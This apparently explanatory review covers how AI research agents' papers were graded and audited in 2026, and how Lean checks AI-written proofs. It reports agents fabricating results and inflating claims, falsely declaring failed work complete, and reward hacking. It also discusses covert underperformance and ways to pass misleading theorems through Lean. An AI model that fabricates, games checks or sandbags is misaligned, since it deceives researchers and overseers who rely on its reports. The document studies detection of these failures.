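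The first question was about the structure of the personas, or characters, that a language model can take on, and how to control them. The second was about how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables has changed from what was expected. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in credits for using the model, a separate budget for GPUs, and full access to the web and its own computer. The papers' authors helped set the budgets and did not hint at promising approaches.

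The experts gave the personas paper an overall grade of 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the prediction paper a 1 ("strong reject"). David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the experiments in the personas paper "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the prediction paper tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

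The agents were much better at engineering. They repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts, although the researchers had to patch one bug in the scaffold. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The graders also thought the literature reviews were good and the opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. They were interested in one minor result, that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

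From the logs, the researchers identified five failure modes:

- *Judgment.* The agents tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as substantive findings.
- *Creativity.* AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and seldom redesigned the experiments.
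- *Backtracking.* Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started afresh, although they had days left.
- *Awareness of resources.* Both left more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- *Instruction drift.* The agents gradually stopped following explicit rules. One had planned at least 36 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

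To check whether the model or the scaffold had caused the failures, the researchers repeated the prediction question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small, and the researchers saw no novel contribution. The failures therefore don't seem to come from one model or one scaffold.

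Two questions are a very small sample. If both papers had come from average human teams, with a 25% chance of acceptance each, NeurIPS would still have rejected both 56% of the time. The low grades and the reasons for them are more informative than the rejections. The graders were also not neutral. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Some of the evaluation's leading authors are also known, as they disclose, for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon.

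The setup may have hurt the agents too. A bug forced the scaffold to restart the agent 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. But the run with more restarts did not fail in noticeably different ways, and more time would probably not have helped agents that stopped early.

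### The human review of ScientistTwo

ScientistTwo appears to show the reverse. It beat the published results on 86 of its 107 problems (80%), although ICML had named 64 of the original papers "spotlights". The average improvement was 25%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. Nam and colleagues used a language model to extract the gains from the papers' tables.

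In one of the 86 successes, ScientistTwo beat a method that looks up similar stretches of past data to forecast a series of numbers, such as electricity use. ScientistTwo's version separated long-term trends from short-term detail and weighted them differently in the forecast. Across seven datasets, this reduced one standard measure of error by about 2.5% and another by less than 0.2%, though it did slightly worse than the original on one dataset. The improvement is real but modest, as is typical in machine learning.

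Nine experienced reviewers then assessed the 33 papers based on NeurIPS problems. On a scale from 1 to 5, with anything above 3 counting as positive, they gave the papers 3.7 for overall maturity and readiness for a top venue. They also compared the papers with human papers accepted at conferences, on a scale where 3 meant equal quality, and the overall score was 3.0. The reviewers slightly preferred the human papers for the soundness of their methods (2.9), and the AI papers for their choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5).

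This is the best result reported in the five evaluations, but the developers organized the review of their own system, and the reviewers saw only its successes. Matching an accepted paper is also less impressive when the system started with that paper's problem and working code. The human authors had to find a problem worth solving and build the first good solution.

### Why the two tests of Claude Opus 4.8 disagree

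ScientistTwo and the shadow evaluations came out within weeks of each other, and both used Claude Opus 4.8. Resources don't explain the different results. The shadow agents had a similar budget and left much of it unused, and they had six days, while ScientistTwo took about two and a half.

The kind of task probably explains most of the gap. ScientistTwo worked on verifiable tasks, in which a program can score the result. In the image-classifier project, for example, anyone can measure whether training takes a third less time and whether accuracy has fallen. Finding out why classifiers learn some pictures earlier than others, by contrast, is open-ended research. Someone has to propose explanations, decide which experiment would distinguish them, choose suitable pictures and judge when the evidence is good enough.

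A score makes it much easier to tell when an approach is failing. ScientistTwo could drop an idea once it scored well below the published method. The shadow agents had to notice failures for themselves, and they responded by making less ambitious claims. Many of the graders' complaints concerned choices that ScientistTwo didn't have to make from scratch, such as which data to use and what to compare a method with.

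The two systems also used Opus 4.8 for different jobs. In ScientistTwo, Gemini 3.6 Flash proposed the ideas and judged most of the results, while Opus 4.8 wrote the code, ran the experiments and revised the drafts. The shadow agents used Opus 4.8 for everything. Opus 4.8 was rated capable in both evaluations at coding and running experiments, where the comparison is fairest.

The judges also differed. ScientistTwo's developers set up their own review and stood to gain from high scores. The shadow graders had nothing to gain from the agent's success and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also knew the problem much better than an ordinary reviewer would, so they could tell when a paper had avoided the hard part. AI reviewers' scores can't resolve the disagreement, because the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which rated ScientistTwo's papers highly, also recommended accepting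 early drafts of the shadow papers.

A better test would be to give ScientistTwo an unpublished, open-ended question and have the same people grade its paper and one from a plain agent, without knowing which was which. If ScientistTwo's paper did well, the scaffold would deserve more credit than this explanation suggests.

Other results fit the distinction between verifiable and open-ended work. Agents have already beaten expert humans at some verifiable research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. The implications for automating AI research depend on how much of that research is open-ended, which *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* leaves unresolved. If most progress comes from improving known scores, systems like ScientistTwo could speed it up a great deal without the judgment that the shadow agents lacked.

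### Results on newer models

No human evaluation of complete papers from the newest models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The shadow evaluation team plans to test more questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two rejections reflect what models could do in mid-2026, not necessarily the limit of what AI can do now.

Newer models score much higher on some relevant tasks. Terminal-Bench Science contains 70 tasks from real research, such as analyzing data, running simulations and fitting models. According to figures that Gusev and Bernal Neira collected in September 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, while the newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. However, these tasks have scores, so the gains are clearest in the kind of work that the shadow agents already did fairly well.

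*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) offers a little evidence on how a newer model plans its work. It studies agents that train a small language model to do better on a test, and distinguishes skill in carrying out the work from skill in choosing a strategy. In six preliminary runs, Claude Fable 5 sometimes did much better than the older Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 32% on a coding test where Fable 5's best run reached 54%. In another run, Fable 5 spent about 72% of its time investigating training speed, which brought no reliable gain and left only 83 minutes for training and evaluation. This resembles the shadow agents' poor use of time, though a single run can't show how common the problem is.

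Outside researchers may also find it hard to test the strongest models. The shadow evaluations did not use Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The researchers are seeking access for future experiments. If they had to use the restricted version, a poor result could reflect the restrictions as much as the model's ability.

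## What turns up when the code and logs are checked

Expert reviewers can judge from a manuscript whether its argument is convincing, but not whether the work behind it took place. Suppose the image-classifier paper reports that training took a third less time, averaged over five runs. The system could have produced the same manuscript, including the error bars, if it did all five runs, did one and reported five, timed the wrong thing because of a bug, or used a script that prints a fixed number without training a classifier.

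Reviewers of human papers mostly trust the authors on such points, but the FARS reviewers could check the artifacts instead. An auditor can often use these to tell the four cases apart, because the code contains the instructions, the logs record what ran, and the raw outputs hold the original numbers.

AI reviewers can score a paper very differently when they have access to its files. In ResearchArena, one agent wrote a paper on protecting privacy in compressed models. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscript gave it 5.3 out of 10, that agent's best score. Three AI reviewers that could also open the files all gave it 0, the score for fabricated or trivial work.

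### The 117 papers from ResearchArena

The three agents in ResearchArena were OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code running K2.5. Each wrote 39 papers. Two of the researchers then reviewed every paper alongside its artifacts, focusing on integrity rather than novelty because reported numbers can be checked against the saved results. Zhang and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that none of the 117 papers would meet the standards of a top venue.

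| What the audit found | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that did not match their artifacts | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments departed from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| Average time per paper | 6.8 hours | 13.0 hours | 4.1 hours |

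The audit sorted the problems into three failure modes. *Fabricated results* are numbers or settings in the paper that disagree with the outputs or the code. In a Kimi Code paper on adapting image models to new conditions, the code contained ready-made benchmark scores and produced the "runs" by adding random variation to them. The published results matched those scores almost exactly. The paper also described analyses that had no code.

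*Underpowered experiments* are real but too small to support the conclusion. They may use one small dataset, one model size or one random seed when the claim needs several. Codex, for instance, tested an idea about image recognition with only one pretrained model on one small image dataset.

A *plan/execution mismatch* occurs when the agent's experiments differ from its plan, or from the manuscript that follows the plan. The classifier project would have one if the agent planned a comparison with skipping pictures at random but never ran it. In a Kimi Code paper on scheduling a computer's tasks, the code that sorted the tasks had bugs, and the result files showed tasks moving around where the paper implied they stayed put.

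These categories are broader than their names suggest. "Fabricated" covers a paper that states a different learning rate from the one in its configuration file, and the count of fabricated references includes real papers with wrong bibliographic details. So the 77% is not the share of Kimi Code papers with invented results. The categories also overlap, because a component described in the paper but missing from the code could count as either fabrication or a mismatch with the plan.

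Still, a fifteenfold difference between agents is too large to explain by definitions alone, and the agents' working habits help account for it. Codex planned the fewest experiments and often presented its papers as pilot studies, so it had few results to report and little occasion to invent any. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time, and Claude Code fell in between. One Claude Code paper, on how compilers optimize programs, claimed results on 87 test programs when the files supported only 20. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents inflate their claims when their experiments turn out weak.

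Better hardware did not help in the one case tested. Codex's average score from AI reviewers with access to the files fell from 4.5 to 4.3 when it had eight faster GPUs for the topics that needed them. All three models are now out of date, so the percentages describe these agents, not AI-written papers in general.

The audit also had no human comparison group. Human research often fails checks of this kind. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study of 204 randomly picked *Science* papers, whose researchers requested the data and code behind each paper and could reproduce only 26% of them. That is a different test, since a paper can fail it simply because an author never sent the data. Still, a mismatch rate above zero doesn't by itself distinguish AI papers from human ones.

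### Audits of FARS and ScientistTwo

The FARS volunteers checked each paper for eight kinds of integrity problem, including invented citations, untraceable results and methods missing from the code. They recorded a violation in 47 of 282 reviews, affecting 39 of the 140 papers, or 28%. At least 31 of those papers were flagged by only one reviewer. Some of these had no second reviewer, so we don't know whether another person would have agreed.

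The flags were concentrated in the lowest-rated papers, with reviewers recording a violation in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a 0 and only 2% of those that gave a 6. Well-rated papers still need an audit, because a reviewer who discovers invented results will probably give a 0 for that reason, while one who doesn't look closely may give a 6. One of the better-liked FARS papers received two 6s and a 4, yet one of its reviewers raised concerns about its files.

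Reviewers treated some problems much more seriously than others. When Tang and colleagues had a language model sort the written comments, 44% of the reviews described at least one of the eight problems, but only 17% recorded a violation. Reviewers recorded a violation in 20 of the 22 reviews that mentioned invented methods or baselines, and in 16 of the 21 that mentioned fabricated results. They recorded one in only 22 of the 64 that mentioned flawed experimental designs, such as unfair comparisons.

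ScientistTwo has the cleanest record of any system here, though its developers did the auditing. Nam and colleagues found no invented references among the 1,814 in 49 papers. They reproduced every reported score by rerunning the code and found that every method description matched the code.

The system needed correcting agents to get a perfect result in the audit. Without them, 19 of 1,840 references were invented, and 11 of 50 papers described a method that differed from the code. One of the 50 solutions had broken the rules of its task to get a better score, and a filter discarded it. The correcting agents look for the same problems as the audit, so the perfect result partly reflects tuning to the test. When a paper's description doesn't match the code, the agents rewrite the description. This gives readers an accurate account of what the code does, but it doesn't change the experiment.

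The reference figures for ScientistTwo and ResearchArena measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. ScientistTwo's figure is the share of references that were bad, 19 of 1,840, or about 1%. ResearchArena's 36% for Claude Code is the share of papers with at least one bad reference. If each of ScientistTwo's 19 bad references had been in a different paper, 38% of its uncorrected papers would have contained one.

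### Programs that compare claims with code

Checking artifacts by hand takes hours, so researchers are building programs to do it. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called ReAgent, which works in two stages. It first lists a paper's claims, with the dataset, settings and reported result for each, and looks for the code behind each claim. For the classifier paper, it would look for the lines that decide which pictures to skip and check that they skip the easy ones. In the second stage, it runs the experiments and compares the new numbers with the reported ones. It may repair a broken file path at this stage but may not change the method.

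Releasing the code is not enough to make a project auditable. Shen and colleagues tried ReAgent on projects from AutoSOTA, a system that modifies the code of published AI papers to raise their scores. They started with 188 projects but had to exclude 92 that lacked something essential, which in 79 cases was a dataset or a trained model.

The researchers found that the code did not match the report in 28 of the remaining 96 projects. The most common problem, in ten projects, was code that did something substantially different from the description. In seven, test answers had leaked into training or tuning. Only one project had a result written directly into the code, so the blatant faking in some Kimi Code papers was rare here.

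Eight of the 28 mismatched projects still reproduced their reported numbers. Such a project can have a real result but a false explanation for it. One report credited a technique with reducing the error in estimates of a treatment's effect from 0.183 to 0.154, but the code used a different technique. Someone who only reran the experiment would have missed the mismatch, and a reader who then used the named technique might not have gotten the same improvement.

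A failed rerun doesn't prove that a report is false. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, and ReAgent got 30.66. But ReAgent couldn't run the full procedure because the file that should have held a trained model contained a web page. It correctly classified the result as blocked rather than contradicted.

The program can help a person decide where to look, but it makes too many mistakes for its findings to be accepted without checking. The published accuracy figures imply that it caught 23 of the 28 mismatched projects and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. Codex, given the same files without ReAgent's procedure, caught 19 and wrongly flagged 47. An earlier auditing method caught all 28, but only because it flagged 94 of the 96 projects. All three used GPT-5.4, and a newer model might do better.

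He, Liu and Chen (2026) take a narrower approach in *From Prose to Properties* that leaves less to a model's judgment. Their tool, ARATEST, turns a claim into a fixed test. Suppose the classifier paper claims that skipping easy pictures shortens training on each of four named datasets. A written declaration specifies the two training times to compare, the four datasets and the margin that counts as a difference. Ordinary code then compares the times. A failure on a fifth dataset that the paper explicitly excludes doesn't count against the claim.

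He and colleagues planted 553 errors in tables of results. ARATEST caught all of them and raised no false alarms on 19 correct controls. A language model given the same evidence caught 342, and one that also had a calculator caught 319.

This precision limits coverage. Of 243 claims in structured records of 33 research projects, the researchers could express only 54 as tests and connect them to evidence. ARATEST produced a verdict on 40 of these, of which 32 held and eight failed. Two failures were previously unreported errors in published papers. In each paper, a sentence contradicted the paper's own table, and its authors confirmed the error. Four other failures came from mistakes in converting papers into the structured format.

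In its basic mode, ARATEST compares a paper's claims with its reported results, so a table of invented numbers would pass if it matched the claims. It can also send an agent to run released code and collect new results. In a trial on the code of two papers, the claims held in four of six such tests, and the other two tests were inconclusive.

### False reports of success

An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for these checks. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite FrontierChallenge, a 2026 benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, of which the best configurations finished 20. The researchers ran ten models from different developers in Claude Code, and three quarters of the failed runs there ended with a message saying that the work was complete.

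Such a false message may be an honest mistake. The agent may have overlooked a step, or assumed that a program worked because it ran without crashing. This type of failure is also fairly easy to catch by comparing the list of required outputs with the files. In other tests that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, automated checkers with access to the logs caught nearly all the failed runs that experimenters had planted, but fewer of the mismatches between paper and code.

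### Agents that cheat

Other failures are harder to put down to carelessness. One is reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as the discarded ScientistTwo solution did. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in a 2026 research swarm, a large group of agents working together, the system accepted 34 of 71 proof tasks because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof.

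A shortcut like this can affect more than one result when agents build on one another's work, so an auditor who finds it has good reason to check everything that relies on it.

Even a low rate of cheating would add up over a long project. If a paper required ten separate tasks, each with an independent 1% risk of cheating, the chance of cheating at least once would be about 10%. At 5% per task, it would be about 40%.

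A scaffold can keep some of this cheating out of the finished papers. Nam and colleagues also ran ScientistTwo with a different coding agent, built on Gemini 3.8 Flash. It succeeded on three of five problems, and they found no rule-breaking in the resulting code. Three projects are a small sample, and because the system discards rule-breaking solutions before writing a paper, clean papers don't show how often a model tried to cheat.

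### Covert underperformance

An agent could also mislead people by doing less than it can while appearing to cooperate. A researcher who sees the poor result may conclude that the idea doesn't work, whereas if the agent had refused, they could have given the task to someone else.

None of the audits described here measured how often this happens, and poor work alone doesn't show it. The agents in the shadow evaluations stopped early with more than half of their model credits unspent, but bad judgment is as good an explanation for that as intent.

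Honest error, fabrication and deliberate underperformance leave different traces, and an artifact check is not equally good at finding them.

| Kind of failure | Example in the classifier project | Can an artifact check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The timer leaves out the time spent choosing pictures | Often, if someone reads the code; a rerun alone repeats the mistake |
| Fabrication | The script prints "33% faster" without training anything | Usually, because no real run produced the number |
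| Deliberate underperformance | The agent drops a version that works and reports that the idea failed | Seldom from one project, because the code and the failed result are both real |

Checking the code and logs can show that a paper's claim doesn't match the record, but not why. When a paper claims 87 test programs and the files support only 20, the agent may have confused its plan with its results, or it may have inflated the number. A reader should reject the claim in either case. Better bookkeeping may prevent the confusion, but an agent that inflates its results needs different training or closer supervision. Logs that the scaffold records automatically are better evidence than logs the agent writes itself, because the agent can make the same errors in its logs as in its paper.

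Full logs may sometimes expose underperformance, for example if they contain a working solution that the agent later abandoned. A low cheating rate doesn't rule out underperformance, because tests for cheating are designed to detect unearned success, and an underperforming agent reports failure.

A more dependable method would be to compare many attempts at equivalent tasks, changing only the stated purpose of the work. If an agent completes 50% of the graded items under one description and 40% under the other, an auditor would need about 390 independent items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, which is far more than a single research project provides.

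## Mathematics, where a computer checks the proof

An audit of code and logs can expose a misreported experiment, but it can't establish that a paper's conclusion is true. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check every step of the argument. AI has also produced its strongest research so far in this field. Between August and December 2026, AI systems greatly improved a long-standing result about prime numbers and solved three famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

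### How Lean checks a proof

A proof in Lean is a piece of code. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a page on the auditing site Go Check Yourself, gives an example that is one line long:

```
theorem Demo.honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The part before `:=` is the statement and the part after it is the proof. Here the proof is `rfl`, which Lean accepts because both sides work out to the same thing. Most proofs are far longer and build on earlier theorems, many of them from a shared library called Mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

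Lean passes every proof to its kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The check does not depend on whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, or on how reliable the author is. If the kernel works properly, it will reject any attempted proof of a false theorem.

Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on, which are assumptions accepted without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, and the third lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection. An author who can't prove a step may write the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. The code still compiles, with a warning, but the placeholder appears in the list of axioms.

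The kernel can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became good at finding such errors. The usual protection is to export a proof and run it through several checkers written by different people. Breitner built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent.

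For years, the main obstacle to checking proofs by computer was the labor of translating them into code. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 person-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Translation this fast made it practical to check long AI-written proofs soon after a model produced them.

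### Four results from 2026

| Result | What people contributed | What they released |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function, 10 August | A staff member with no mathematical training set the goal and mostly sent encouragement | A paper and a Lean proof |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations, 8 September | OpenAI's researchers chose the problem, moved agents onto it and passed promising ideas between groups | A 166-page report and a Lean proof |
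| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | A number theorist guided the approach until late in the work | A four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean |
| Invariant subspace problem, 2 December | Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation | A five-page paper and 3,753 lines of Lean |

**Zeros of the zeta function.** The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the relevant zeros lie on one vertical line. By 2020, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%.

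Jarred Sumner, the staff member, had asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas without success in the first session, then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half in the second. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. According to an appendix to the resulting paper, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026), one copy was trying to find an upper limit on a certain quantity. That calculation was unsuccessful, but a counterpart of it seemed to show that at least half of the zeros lie on the line. Claude expected this to be wrong and assigned separate reviewers to look for specific errors. After the argument passed review, Sumner asked whether the figure could go higher.

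The improved proof builds on work by Hugh Montgomery from 1973. Suppose a region contains *N* zeros, counting a zero *m* times if it is repeated *m* times, so that adding up *m* over the distinct zeros gives *N*. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, Montgomery showed that adding up *m*² gives at most about 4*N*/3. The expression *m*(2 − *m*) is 1 for an unrepeated zero, 0 for a double one and negative for the rest, so its total can't exceed the number of unrepeated zeros. That total is at least about 2*N* − 4*N*/3, or two thirds of *N*. Claude replaced the sum with a matrix, a table of numbers, and proved a corresponding inequality without assuming the hypothesis. This showed that at least two thirds of the zeros are on the line, and refining the argument raised the figure to 67.2%. By the paper's calculation, arguments using only this information can't prove more than about 68.2% for unrepeated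 zeros.

**The Navier–Stokes equations** describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would stop describing it. OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen to a fluid that starts at rest if a smooth outside force acts on it. In their solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. The proof settles the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute officially stated it for its million-dollar Millennium Prizes. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that it doesn't settle the version most people have in mind, in which no outside force acts on the fluid.

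People steered this project much more than the August one. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), researchers heard rumors that two of the prize problems had been solved, and on 1 September they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without internal friction, in around 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and pass them on, and the group that found the proof had received ideas this way.

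That group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the project began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Solving the problem took about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many as the August result. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Other mathematicians had been working on closely related results, and a dispute over credit followed.

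**The Riemann hypothesis.** In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (2026) judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution. Just over three months later, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude that all the relevant zeros lie on the line. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) explains that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. The proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis, about a family of related functions. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz that month).

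There was no ordinary paper for experts to read, so checking the proof depended entirely on the Lean code. Volunteers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a check in which that version passed all six kernels.

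**The invariant subspace problem.** When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay on the axis, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem concerns operators on a Hilbert space, a space that can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. An operator is a rule that moves every point without stretching distances by more than a fixed factor, and a rotation is one example. The problem asks whether every operator must have an invariant subspace larger than a single point and smaller than the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace. Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the argument takes only five pages.

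Together, these results are much stronger evidence of ability than an accepted conference paper. A weak system can get a paper accepted by submitting enough papers, but repeated attempts can't make a false theorem provable. Failed attempts still matter for judging reliability and cost. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they tried, more than twice what they used to solve Navier–Stokes.

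The results also fit the distinction between verifiable and open-ended research. In three of the four cases, the AI answered a question that mathematicians had already stated precisely. The August result is a partial exception, because Claude was asked for one theorem and recognized that it could prove another worthwhile one.

### When Lean checks the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement matches the author's English description. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version about all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the false version.

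A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. The following code proves a statement whose condition can never be met:

```
theorem strange (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

In English, the first line means that if a natural number *n* is less than 0, then 2 + 2 = 5. No natural number is less than 0, so the assumption is contradictory. The second line uses that contradiction to prove the theorem, since in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Lean is right to accept the proof, because the theorem does not imply that 2 + 2 = 5 in any case that can occur. But a person who saw only the conclusion and the successful check could be badly misled.

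In a research paper, the impossible condition might combine several technical requirements that each look reasonable. One way to rule this out is to give an example that meets all of them. The main theorems of Claude's August paper avoid the problem because their Lean versions assume no unproved hypotheses about the zeta function.

Sonny's demonstrations include six other ways to get a misleading theorem past an ordinary Lean build:

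| Trick | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Declare "2 + 2 = 5" to be an axiom | The list of axioms |
| Write `sorry` instead of a proof | The build warning and the list of axioms |
| Use a number system with only one number, so that 2 + 2 and 5 are the same | Reading the statement |
| Redefine the plus sign so that it adds an extra 1 | Reading the definitions |
| Define "prime" in a way that includes 1 | Reading the definitions |
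| Turn off the kernel's check | Checking the stored proof again |

Few figures exist on how often AI-written proofs go wrong in these ways. The research swarm that passed nearly half of its proof tasks through a shortcut in a definition was a single project. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena Project found that in about 38 of these cases, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, so this was not cheating. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a lesser result.

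People overstate what they have checked, too. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. Deliberate attacks on the kernel seem to be rarer. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

Lean has a tool called Comparator that prevents some of these problems. One file contains only the statement to be proved, another contains the proof, and the user lists the permitted axioms. Comparator then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement using only those axioms. Someone still has to check that the statement matches the intended theorem.

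For the Riemann hypothesis, this was fairly easy. Mathlib already had a statement of it, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the later proof. Other theorems need many more definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. According to the Xena Project post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The proof is some evidence that the definitions are right, because a wrong one would often make the theorem false.

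### An audit of the invariant subspace proof

A careful check has to address each of these risks separately, as in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026).

The auditors first traced each term in the theorem's statement back to its definition in Mathlib and confirmed that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces. This mattered because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already published counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, in the 1980s. The auditors also wrote their own version of the statement using only Mathlib's definitions and confirmed that Anthropic's proof established it.

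The auditors then tested whether the proof depended on the word "closed". The problem concerns only closed subspaces, which contain every point that their members get arbitrarily close to. Without this requirement, every operator on such a space has an invariant subspace. One example consists of all finite combinations of a nonzero point and the points produced by applying the operator to it repeatedly. The operator maps this collection into itself, and the collection is too small to fill the whole space. When the auditors removed "closed" from the statement, Lean rejected the proof. They also proved in Lean that the altered statement was false.

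To check the proof itself, the auditors rebuilt it from the source files on an isolated system, without running any of Anthropic's scripts. Three kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted it. The auditors traced the 55,855 definitions and theorems behind the result and found only the three standard axioms and no placeholders. To confirm that one of the checkers could reject a proof, they removed a necessary axiom from its permitted list, and it rejected this one.

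The audit also compares the theorem with earlier literature. Two manuscripts from 2023 had reached the opposite conclusion, that every operator of this kind has an invariant subspace, and Claude's counterexample shows that both are wrong.

### Newness and understanding

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is new. For a famous open problem this hardly matters, because experts would usually know if someone had solved it. Lesser results need a literature search. Copies of Claude downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already proved the August result. They found that Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya had asked in print what would follow if Montgomery's proof no longer needed the Riemann hypothesis, which is good evidence that the answer was new. Establishing novelty for hundreds of papers on obscure questions would take far more work.

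A computer may also check a proof that nobody understands. Rubinstein has been using Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write a guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the hypothesis from one central inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims but doesn't fully prove any of them, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those claims.

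Poor writing can be an obstacle as well as length. In August, Alpöge released a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, about whether the six-dimensional sphere can have a certain geometric structure. Quanta Magazine reported that Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, called it "so poorly written". The invariant subspace proof is easier to study because it is short, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation of it.

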